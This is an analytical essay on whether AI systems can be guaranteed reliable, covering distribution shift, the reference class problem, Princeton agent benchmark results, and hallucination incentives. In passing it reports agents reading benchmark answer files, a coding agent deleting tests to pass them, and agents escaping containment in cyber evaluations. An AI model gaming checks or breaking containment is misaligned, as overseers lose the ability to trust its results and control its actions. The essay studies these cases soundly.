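Majumdar also shows that a system's lowest average score over all possible task distributions is its score on its worst task, because all the probability could fall on that task. Guaranteeing an average of 95% whatever users ask therefore means guaranteeing 95% on every task. The strict standard requires this because it applies to any task a user sets.

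This part of Majumdar's argument is sound. He also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution of tasks can destroy generality, provided the system fails on at least one task. A distribution shift is a difference between the tasks a system was tested on and those it is later given. Majumdar measures it by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of tasks. To create a shift of size ε, he mixes a share ε of a task the system fails into the old distribution.

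But a small shift can do only limited damage. If f(t) is the score on task t and always lies between 0 and 1, then for any two distributions μ and μ′ that differ by ε in total variation,

|E_{t∼μ′}[f(t)] − E_{t∼μ}[f(t)]| ≤ ε.

If two task distributions share 1 − ε of their probability, shifting from one to the other can lower an average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most ε. At worst, the shift replaces tasks that score 1 with tasks that score 0 in the remaining share ε. The same limit applies to a success rate, which is an average of ones and zeros.

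Suppose a model succeeds on 97% of tasks and its maker promises 95%. After a shift of one percentage point, the model still succeeds on at least 96%, and only a shift of more than two points can break the promise. An arbitrarily small shift can break it only if the true success rate equals the promised one. Majumdar's theorem requires a shift larger than the permitted failure rate δ, so his statement about arbitrarily small shifts doesn't follow from it.

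His argument against universal robustness has a similar gap. He claims that a robustness guarantee fails if some change to the tasks, such as rewording them, noticeably lowers the score on any nonzero share of them. But his definition allows scores to drop on a certain share of tasks. If the guarantee allows drops on 5% of tasks and rewording causes them on 1%, the guarantee still holds. The proof works only if the permitted share is zero.

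Very strict promises are still fragile because they leave little room for a margin, and a promise of zero failures leaves none. Carchidi's figure of 99.999% permits ten failures per million tasks. Suppose a model has only five. If one request in 100,000 is of a new kind on which the model always fails, its failures will rise to about 15 per million, which breaks the promise.

In practice, the larger problem is that unanticipated tasks can cause large shifts. If 30% of requests are of kinds that never occurred in the tests, the shift is at least 30 points. A model with a tested success rate of 97% could fall to about 68% if it fails on everything new. It might do much better, but the tests can't show that. Developers can't measure the shift in advance because they don't know what users will ask for. For a user whose only request is of a new kind, the share of new tasks is 100%, so the limit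 on the damage doesn't rule out a success rate of zero.

### One request, several error rates

Even a familiar request can belong to several classes of task with different error rates. A nurse might photograph a handwritten note in Portuguese from a child's previous doctor. The note gives the child's weight and a prescription in milligrams per kilogram, and she asks a model for the dose in millilitres. Suppose the model's maker has these (invented) test results.

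| Class of task | Tests | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Drug dose calculations | 5,000 | 1% |
| Questions about scanned documents | 20,000 | 4% |
| Foreign-language medical notes | 1,000 | 6% |
| Dose calculations from scanned foreign-language notes | 8 | None |

All five rows describe her request correctly, and the maker could honestly quote any of them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An individual case belongs to many classes, the frequency of an outcome differs between them, and nothing about the case determines which class is the right one. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability, not just those that define probability as a frequency. He proposes treating probabilities as conditional from the start. On that view, asking for the model's chance of error on this request makes sense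 only if we say what kind of request it is.

The narrowest class in the table is the least informative, although it seems a sensible choice because it takes the most information into account. After eight tests without a failure, the nurse can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 31%. If she narrowed the class further, to this handwriting and this drug, she would soon have no tests. The narrowest possible class contains only her request, on which the error rate will turn out to be either 0% or 100%.

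The broader classes have more data, but their error rates don't limit the error rate on her kind of request. If one scanned document in 100 is a foreign-language note of this type, the model could fail on every one of them and still have an error rate of only 4% on scanned documents. A maker could try to close this gap by testing every combination of features, but 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the document is handwritten, produce over a million combinations. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for each combination would take about three billion tests in total, all without a failure.

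Statistical models can pool evidence across classes, as the ADeLe assessors do, which is a reasonable way to estimate performance on a combination with few tests. But someone still has to choose which features to record, and two tasks with the same features get the same prediction, however different they are in other ways.

The same difficulty arises in the theory of knowledge. Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, holds roughly that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In 1998, Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued that the theory faces a "generality problem": any particular process is an instance of many types, some reliable and some not, so the theory can't be applied until someone specifies which type counts. Their point applies to the model as well as to the task. The nurse's answer came from "a language model", from "this model reading a photograph"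 and from "this model working out a dose without a second check", and each may have a different record.

Some reliabilists reply that context or psychology determines the relevant type. Conee and Feldman doubted that any such rule could select the right type in every case without relying on our prior judgment of whether the belief is justified. A nurse doesn't need a general solution to that problem, because she can choose a rate based on the stakes. Since an overdose could kill the child, she has good reason to take the highest well-supported rate, 6%, treat it as possibly too low, and check the dose.

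Even if a guarantee accurately gives a rate for a class of tasks, someone still has to decide whether that class is the one that matters for a particular request. The maker of an ordinary product largely settles this by describing the intended use, but a maker that sells a model for any purpose leaves the decision to the user.

### What a maker could still promise

Nobody can truthfully promise success on every task, because some tasks are impossible. Testing also can't establish a success rate that holds for whatever users bring, because the rate would have to hold on kinds of tasks that nobody has tested. The no-free-lunch theorems show that a guarantee for a learning system needs an assumption about the problems it will meet, and Rice's theorem shows that no single method of certification will work for every program, but neither result rules out other guarantees.

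A maker can still offer a useful guarantee that allows for some unanticipated tasks. If its model succeeds on 97% of a specified mix of tasks, it could promise 95% success as long as no more than 2% of requests are for kinds of task outside that mix and the rest arrive in the tested proportions. Even if the model failed on every new task, it would succeed on just over 95% of all requests. The new tasks would not have to be known in advance, but someone would have to count them as they arrived.

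Such a promise would suit a hospital that sends the model thousands of requests a month and can tolerate a known share of errors. It would be much less useful to the nurse, because her request might be among the 2% that the model gets wrong.

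## How consistently current models perform tasks they were trained for

The critic's third premise is that current models fail irregularly at tasks within their stated purpose. The fairest test of this premise uses tasks that developers trained their models for, because failures on new kinds of task are less surprising.

### What a model is trained for

Pretraining trains a language model for only one task, predicting the next token. If the training text includes thousands of emails about airline refunds, the model learns to predict those emails, whether or not the airline paid the right amount. Post-training is closer to what people usually mean by training for a task, because developers choose kinds of work, such as changing bookings, and grade the model's attempts.

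Grading may reward only a high average. If each success earns one point and each failure earns none, raising the success rate on one task from 80% to 90% adds as much to the average as raising the rate on another from zero to 10%. The first change makes the model's results more consistent, but the second makes them less consistent, because a model that always failed now occasionally succeeds.

Outsiders seldom know which tasks a model was trained on, because companies don't publish full lists. They can more easily identify the tasks its developer anticipated, which also include kinds of task the developer only tested for. Web research and airline customer service almost certainly count, since companies sell models for both and researchers had published well-known benchmarks for both by 2024. An individual request can still combine familiar elements in a new way.

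### The Princeton tests

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University used those two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026. Each model worked as an agent, meaning that surrounding software let it use tools and take many steps before finishing.

The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Each has one correct answer. In the second, τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so the Princeton group used the other 26.

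The group varied the conditions in several ways:

- It ran each task repeatedly without changing anything.
- It had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction.
- It made the agent's tools fail at random, with a probability of 20%.
- It changed the format of data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".
- It asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100.

GPT-4o also read the records of the airline conversations and looked for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

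Where possible, the researchers set the models to choose the most likely token every time, but reasoning models don't offer this setting. Even with this setting, runs can differ. Adding numbers in a different order can slightly change how a computer rounds the result, and the order can depend on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model picks.

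The researchers also had to fix problems with their own test before publishing their final results. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, agents working on GAIA could access a stored file containing the correct answers, and many went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The software also made agents fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet.

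### Scoring consistency

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p. The variance of the outcome, a standard measure of how much it differs from run to run, is p(1 − p). This is largest, at 1/4, when p is 50%. Rabanser and colleagues divide the variance by this maximum and subtract the result from 1:

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

They calculate this for each task, using the observed share of successes as p, and average the results. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half the runs succeed.

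Two imaginary systems with the same accuracy can therefore score very differently.

| System | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | At least one success in five runs | Five successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 0.64 | 99.999% | 59% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest | 90% | 1 | 90% | 90% |

If a computer can check every attempt, the first system is more useful, because trying again almost always works. If nobody can check the results in daily use, the second is easier to manage, because a firm that does the same tasks repeatedly could try each once, find the 10% that fail and give those to a person. Someone with a single new task has a 90% chance of success with either system.

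The current version of the study corrects an error in this calculation. The earlier formula overestimated the variance of any task with mixed results and gave it a score of zero. For example, a task that succeeded in four out of five runs scored 0 instead of 0.36. Consistency figures quoted from the earlier version are therefore too low.

The corrected score is slightly too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time on every task should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2, because chance often produces uneven results such as four successes and one failure.

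The score also gives equal credit for always failing and always succeeding. A user may care more about whether a model that has just completed a task would fail if it did the same task again. If C is the outcome consistency, a is the accuracy and K is the number of runs per task, the chance of this is about

(1 − C) / 4a × K / (K − 1).

The first fraction is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of p. The second corrects for the small number of runs.

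### Airline customer service

Three models illustrate the progress on τ-bench. The scores, except those in the last row, come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Claude 3 Haiku is a small model from 2024, and GPT-5.5 is among the newest in the study.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
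|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Attempts without a broken rule | 36% | 95% | 94% |
| Successes that would fail if repeated | 44% | 13% | 8% |

The study describes five runs per task, but these figures are consistent with three. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5%, for example, matches 62 correct answers out of 78 (three runs of 26 tasks), but no whole number out of 130 (five runs) gives that percentage. Assuming three runs, GPT-5.5's runs disagreed on five tasks, GPT-5.2's on six and Claude 3 Haiku's on seven. A difference of one task in 26 could easily be due to chance, so the consistency scores alone are weak evidence of either progress or stagnation.

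The last row, calculated from the formula above, shows a clearer improvement. Claude 3 Haiku was nearly as consistent as GPT-5.2 mainly because it kept failing the same tasks, and almost half of its few successes would probably not have happened again. GPT-5.5 repeated its successes much more often. It completed 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks in all three runs, compared with 12 or 13 for GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.5 was also much better at judging whether it had succeeded. Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, so a score of 0.89 means the gap averaged 11 percentage points. Discrimination is measured by AUROC, as it was for the ADeLe assessors, so Claude 3 Haiku's 0.41 is worse than guessing. The models stated their confidence only after finishing the task, so even an accurate rating comes too late to prevent a mistaken refund.

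Rule-breaking fell sharply after Claude 3 Haiku but not between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 broke a rule in four attempts and GPT-5.5 in five, according to the GPT-4o judge, which can make mistakes. GPT-5.5's violations had an average severity of 0.6, slightly above medium, on a scale where low counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all 15 models.

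Gemini 2.5 Pro scored much higher when the benchmark was restricted to 26 verified tasks. Its accuracy was 52.8% on the original benchmark, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, and 71.8% on the verified tasks. Its predictability score, which combines calibration and discrimination, rose from 0.56 to 0.78. A wrong answer key makes a correct and confident response look like an overconfident mistake, so some of the apparent unreliability of AI models in older tests may have come from errors in the tests.

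### Research questions

GPT-5.5 looks worse on GAIA, and Google's recent models look better. The table uses scores from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. The last column is again calculated with the formula, and it shows a range because there may have been three or five runs.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Accuracy kept after rewording | Successes that would fail if repeated |
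|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 69% | 18–22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 82% | 16–19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 86% | 7–8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 88% | 6–8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 91% | 20–24% |

Google's models improved on almost every measure. A success by Gemini 3.5 Flash was much more likely to be repeatable than one by Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the newer model's stated confidence was a worse guide to which answers were right. Its discrimination score of 0.57 is only slightly better than guessing, so a user who checked only the answers with the lowest stated confidence would miss many of the wrong ones. Its stated confidence also differed from its actual success rate by an average of 21 percentage points.

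GPT-5.5 was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but less consistent. If it tried the same questions again, it would probably fail at least a fifth of those it had answered correctly. Its confidence ratings were comparatively informative. Princeton reports that neither GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor.

The amount of work GPT-5.5 did also varied from run to run. Princeton's *Agent* page for the model lists an overall consistency score of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. These scores include whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time, money and computation. On GAIA, the standard deviation of its resource use was roughly half the average, compared with a sixth on τ-bench. A company paying per use could therefore pay noticeably more for the same question on one run than on the next, even if the answer were always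 right.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that much of the difference between the benchmarks comes from how the work is structured. An airline agent has a short list of tools, so even a misunderstood request leads to one of a few actions. On the open web, a slightly different reading of a question can send the agent to different pages, and the later steps build on what it finds there. If this is right, good results in customer service are weak evidence of good results in open-ended research, even though both are anticipated tasks.

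### Rewording and technical faults

In tests by Princeton researchers, agents coped better with broken tools than with reworded instructions. Averaged over the two benchmarks, eight of the 15 agents kept all their accuracy when tools failed at random, and the worst kept 81%. When the researchers reworded the instructions, the agents kept between 76% and 96%. A developer can teach an agent a general response to a failed tool, such as trying again, but there is no equivalent when the agent misreads an instruction without any sign of an error.

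These robustness scores give each agent's accuracy after a change as a share of its ordinary accuracy, capped at 100%. Random variation between runs can therefore lower an average score but can't raise it above 100%, which makes agents look a little more fragile than they are. Weak models can also score well because they have little accuracy to lose. Claude 3 Haiku kept 100% of its accuracy on reworded airline tasks, but that accuracy was only 20.5%. Some of GPT-4o's paraphrases may have changed the meaning of an instruction, in which case a different answer would not be a fault.

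The tests covered only a few kinds of technical change. An airline that replaces its booking system might change far more than the format of a time, so high scores on these tests don't show how well an agent would handle the new system.

### Whether models have become more reliable

In 2024, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reported in Nature that larger and more heavily post-trained language models were more accurate overall, but that there was no range of easy tasks that users could count on them to get right. The newer models also often gave plausible wrong answers where older ones had avoided the question. The researchers tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families that were much weaker than today's.

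The Princeton results show progress since then, especially in calibration and in following rules. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Outcome consistency did not reliably improve across both benchmarks. Agents were fairly consistent in the kinds of action they chose, but less consistent in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because more capable models have more ways to approach a task.

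Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability improved reliability only slightly. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. It leaves out safety so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare but serious harm. On the dashboard, the least accurate agent has an average accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability score of 0.69, while Gemini 3.5 Flash has an accuracy of 80.0% and a score of 0.85.

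That comparison exaggerates the lag, because even a poor model can get a high reliability score by failing consistently and losing little when conditions change. It is fairer to compare how far each agent fell short of a perfect score. Between those two agents, the share of attempts that failed fell by 76%, from 83.3% to 20.0%, while the shortfall in reliability fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15. By this measure, reliability improved substantially, though still less than accuracy.

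The tests show at most that some leading models of mid-2026 were still noticeably inconsistent on anticipated tasks. They don't show this for every later model. Princeton, for example, had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8.

The tests also can't provide the kind of failure rate that engineers give for other products. The Princeton researchers argue that such a rate requires an agreed definition of failure, a known pattern of use and a fixed range of conditions, and that AI agents currently have none of these. An agent might reach the right result unsafely, for example by changing a booking without checking the customer's identity.

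The number of tasks also limits what the results can show. Even if a model had completed all 26 airline tasks in every run, and those tasks were a random sample of customers' requests, this would establish with 95% confidence only that the model fails on fewer than about 11% of such requests. Running the same tasks more often would measure consistency on those tasks better but would not replace testing others.

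### Longer tasks

METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, rates tasks by how long they take skilled people, then fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve passes through those success rates. In METR's 2025 study, the 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as the 50% horizons.

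A 50% chance of success corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, and an 80% chance to odds of 4 to 1. If the odds keep improving fourfold each time the task becomes five times shorter, a 99% chance requires tasks about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would then have a 99% horizon of about three minutes. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the measured range and assumes that the 2025 ratio still holds, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it shows how misleading a 50% horizon would be as an operating envelope.

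METR's curve plots average success against difficulty, so it also doesn't show whether a model at its 50% horizon succeeds half the time on every task or always succeeds on half the tasks. Finding out requires running the same tasks repeatedly, as in the Princeton tests.

### Longer conversations and answers

Most benchmarks put the whole task in the first message, but people often explain what they want bit by bit. In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues divided instructions for coding, mathematics and other tasks into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the full instructions at once.

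Most of the decline was in consistency. The models' performance on their best runs fell by only about 15%, while the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message, the models did nearly as well as with the original wording, so the decline was not mainly due to information lost in splitting the instructions. The models often guessed at details the user had not yet given, answered too early and then relied on that answer even after later messages contradicted it. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recover better. But developers train models for ordinary tasks like these, and a high score on complete instructions was still a poor guide to how the same models handled the same work in conversation.

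A model's reliability can also fall within a single long answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the factual claims in long responses by 11 open models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The larger models made fewer false claims at the start of a response, but their error rates rose faster as the response continued. On one set of questions, the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models began with 63% of its claims false, and that rate rose by 14% over the response. The largest Qwen3 model began with 11% false, but its rate rose by 153%.

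These are relative increases, which imply that false claims rose from 63% to about 72% for the small model and from 11% to about 28% for the large one. The large model remained far more accurate, although Chakrabarti summarizes the result as bigger models being less reliable. A ceiling also affects the headline comparison, in which the decline grows up to 39 times faster with size, because a model that begins with 90% of its claims false can get only slightly worse.

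Among the models tested for this effect, the larger ones were considerably more likely to make a false claim after another false claim than after a true one. In the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The comparison uses only responses that contain both true and false claims, to limit the effect of difficult topics.

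A likely reason is that a language model treats its own earlier words as part of the text to continue. Once it has given a scientist the wrong university, an invented professor at that university may be a natural continuation. The model's uncertainty about the next token rose at the first false claim but returned to normal almost immediately. A program that detects hallucinations by measuring the model's uncertainty may therefore catch the first mistake and miss those that follow.

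To test whether this process causes errors, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to steer the weaker one away from tokens on which the two disagreed unusually strongly. This reduced false claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74% in six models. This is good evidence that some errors come from how an answer unfolds as well as from missing knowledge. But the models are small by current standards, and the largest commercial models may not show the same trend with size.

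### Whether enough capability would make reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues think the reliability of current models needs separate measurement because these models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Some people argue that separate measurement is unnecessary because sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model with perfect accuracy, which would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence in every answer.

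The consistency formula shows when the objection starts to matter. For a given accuracy a, outcome consistency is lowest when the model has the same chance of success on every task, so

C ≥ (2a − 1)².

At 80% accuracy, about the best in the Princeton tests, consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. At 99% accuracy it must be at least 0.96, and at 99.9% at least 0.996. A separate consistency score therefore becomes nearly redundant only when accuracy is well above the levels measured in those tests.

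Rabanser and colleagues also reply that researchers keep inventing harder benchmarks, so models will remain far from perfect for the foreseeable future. This argument is less convincing because if a model correctly handles 99.9% of the requests from an airline's customers, its failures on a harder benchmark don't matter to the airline. For work that stays the same, progress in capability could eventually solve the consistency problem even if no developer worked on consistency directly.

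A high success rate on one set of instructions doesn't establish robustness, because it places no limit on how badly a model might do when people phrase the instructions differently. A developer can reduce this risk by testing many phrasings, but the results cover only the kinds of variation tested. Accuracy also doesn't limit the harm done by the remaining failures. An agent that handles 999 of 1,000 bookings correctly is 99.9% accurate whether its one error is misspelling a name or cancelling the wrong family's flights.

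## What trust on unanticipated tasks requires

Tests can show how a model handles airline bookings, but nobody can test it on a task nobody has foreseen. People still regularly give one another such tasks. A family doctor, for example, sees patients with all kinds of complaints, including some that are new to her, and they don't ask for her failure rate on each one.

### The family doctor

Suppose 1,000 patients bring a doctor new complaints. She treats 900 correctly, refers 90 to specialists and gets 10 wrong. Her 1% error rate matters more for trust than the 90% of cases she solves herself. She can promise to treat each complaint competently or refer it, even though she can't promise a cure.

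Her patients' trust is reasonable only under certain conditions:

- She has a dependable floor, meaning that she handles common complaints properly almost every time. Without this condition, she could avoid all mistakes by referring everybody.
- She recognizes most of the cases that are beyond her.
- Other people can roughly foresee where she will fail. Her patients can guess that she knows more about coughs than about rare tropical diseases, so they know when to ask for a second opinion.
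- Her mistakes usually do limited harm. She doesn't perform heart surgery in her office, and a patient who gets no better can come back.
- Her aims stay the same when a case is strange. She is still trying to make the patient well, and not just to close the file.

A developer can check a model's performance floor with ordinary tests because the floor concerns anticipated tasks. The other conditions have to hold outside the tests, but they are less demanding than competence. Noticing that a rash is unfamiliar, for example, is usually easier than diagnosing it. The dangerous exceptions are cases that look ordinary, such as a heart attack that feels like indigestion.

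### An earlier list of requirements for machines

*Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 workshop paper by Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, sets out similar requirements. They expected a general-purpose system to accomplish a wide range of tasks, including some its designers did not foresee. They argued that a specialized system only needs to be reliable in a specified range of situations, but that an evaluator of a general system also needs to know what happens outside that range.

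They asked that such a system's performance decline gradually as conditions worsen, and that it notice trouble and respond sensibly, for instance by asking for help, returning to a safer situation or gathering more information. They thought it unrealistic to demand that it never break down. An ordinary test score can't show whether the system responds sensibly, because a sudden fall to zero could mean either that it malfunctioned or that it sensibly stopped and warned someone.

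The paper suggests plotting performance against the distance between the training conditions and the new ones. If performance fell gradually, users would have some reason to trust the system slightly beyond its tests. But measuring that distance requires a theory of how tasks differ, which Bieger and colleagues said had yet to be invented. ADeLe partly meets this need by placing tasks on common scales of difficulty, though its predictions of success are less accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks.

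Bieger and colleagues also wanted evidence of understanding, because a system can perform well on a task for reasons that no longer hold when conditions change slightly. An evaluator would check whether the system can predict a phenomenon, achieve goals that involve it, explain it and recreate it. Pan and colleagues similarly count a correct answer from invalid reasoning as a failure. They also warn that the reasoning a model writes out may not reflect the process that produced its answer, so reading it is an imperfect check.

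The last requirement in the 2016 paper is that a system adapt its behaviour to new situations without changing its core values. The worry was that a system that keeps learning might "improve" by changing how it measures success. Most language models don't update their parameters while people use them, so this danger applies less to them. But a fixed model can still pursue the wrong aim in a new situation. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests could delete the tests. Pan and colleagues cite cyber evaluations in which the evaluators had reduced or disabled the usual safeguards, and agents escaped containment and affected real systems.

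### Answering only when confident

A system can imitate the doctor's referrals by answering only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstaining, either by declining the task or by passing it on. This is called selective prediction, and the share of tasks the system answers is called its coverage. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, but it makes the remaining answers more accurate if the system is right more often when it is more confident.

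The best threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and abstaining scores zero. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L,

which is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L). When a mistake costs as much as a correct answer is worth, the threshold is 50%. When it costs nine times as much, the threshold is 90%, and at 99 times it is 99%.

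The rule needs good discrimination as well as good calibration. Consider two imaginary models that each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80% on every question | 98% on 700 questions, 38% on 300 |
| Correct answers | 800 | 686 + 114 |
| Calibration error | None | None |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Questions answered at a 90% threshold | None | 700 |
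| Wrong answers at that threshold | None | 14 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold below 80% accepts all 200 mistakes, and any above 80% rejects every answer. With Model B, a firm can accept 700 answers, of which 2% are wrong, and give the other 300 questions to a person.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model that is always wrong has no calibration error if it always reports 0% confidence. Users who notice the reported confidence will ignore the answers, but those who overlook it will be left with only false answers.

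A firm has to choose its threshold using tasks it already has. The threshold works on a new kind of task only if answers given with 98% confidence are still right as often as before. If Model B reported 98% confidence on an unfamiliar kind of contract but was right 60% of the time, the firm would accept all of those answers and discover the errors only through their consequences.

### Conformal prediction

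Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, turns confidence scores into a guarantee. The system gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability.

Suppose a clinic has a program that takes a photograph and assigns a probability to each skin condition on a list. The clinic wants sets of conditions that include the true one at least 90% of the time. The clinic proceeds as follows.

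1. It collects 99 photographs with known diagnoses that the program did not train on.
2. For each, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability the program gave to the true condition. A high score means that the truth surprised the program.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.85.
4. For a new photograph, it lists every condition whose score is no higher than 0.85, meaning that the program gives it a probability of at least 15%.

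If the new case resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among them. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that it falls among the lowest 90, in which case the list includes the true condition. In general, with n old cases and a permitted miss rate α, the clinic uses the score ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the cutoff, where the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee holds even for a poor program, but its lists are longer.

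If a clinic treats a list with one condition as a diagnosis and refers patients with longer lists, those diagnoses could be wrong much more than 10% of the time, because the 90% applies to all the lists together. The lists for patients with a rare disease could also be wrong much more often than 10% of the time.

"Resembles" here means that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning every order in which they might have arrived was equally likely. Pan and colleagues note that dependence between successive cases breaks this assumption in streaming data. During an outbreak, for example, one case makes a similar one more likely. A new kind of case also breaks the assumption. If a patient's condition is missing from the program's list, no set can include the right answer, so the method gives that patient no guarantee.

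Conformal prediction is harder to apply to language models because nobody can list all the possible answers to most requests. Researchers have adapted it to set a threshold for when a model should abstain, which limits the rate of wrong answers without requiring a list. The limit still depends on new requests resembling those used to set it. Conformal prediction is therefore a good way to support a guarantee on anticipated tasks, but it can't extend one to a kind of task that was absent from the data.

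### Why language models guess

A language model would need to recognize its limits without past cases of the same kind to rely on. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that current training works against this. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation begins with pretraining. Suppose someone mixes true statements with randomly chosen false ones in equal numbers and uses a pretrained model to sort them, calling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

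rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small too, because each person has 364 wrong dates. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore often generate false ones, even if its training text contained no mistakes.

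Such errors are likely for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method of using the share of items seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen. Spelling and grammar have regular patterns, so a model can apply them to sentences it has never seen. This suggests a model might handle the regular parts of an unanticipated task well and invent the arbitrary details just as fluently.

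Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for it. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, which is better than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave only partial credit.

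On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. A developer who chose between them by accuracy would release o4-mini, even though it made nearly four times as many mistakes and is therefore less trustworthy on unfamiliar questions.

Human ratings also push models toward confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers use those ratings to train a reward model, a program that scores answers during post-training, and the reward model learns the same preference.

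*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The two claims are compatible if the proof counts any output other than the true answer as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues observe that a program that used a database of questions and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood. But it would be useless for most of what people ask, so a general-purpose model, like a family doctor, needs a high minimum level of competence as well as a habit of referring questions it can't answer.

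### Whether newer models abstain better

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four leading models. They also tried a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table's figures follow from the published scores, with rounding.

| Model | Right / wrong / declined | With the safeguard | Share of given answers that were wrong |
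|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% | Fell from 28% to 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% | Fell from 47% to 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% | Fell from 49% to 29% |
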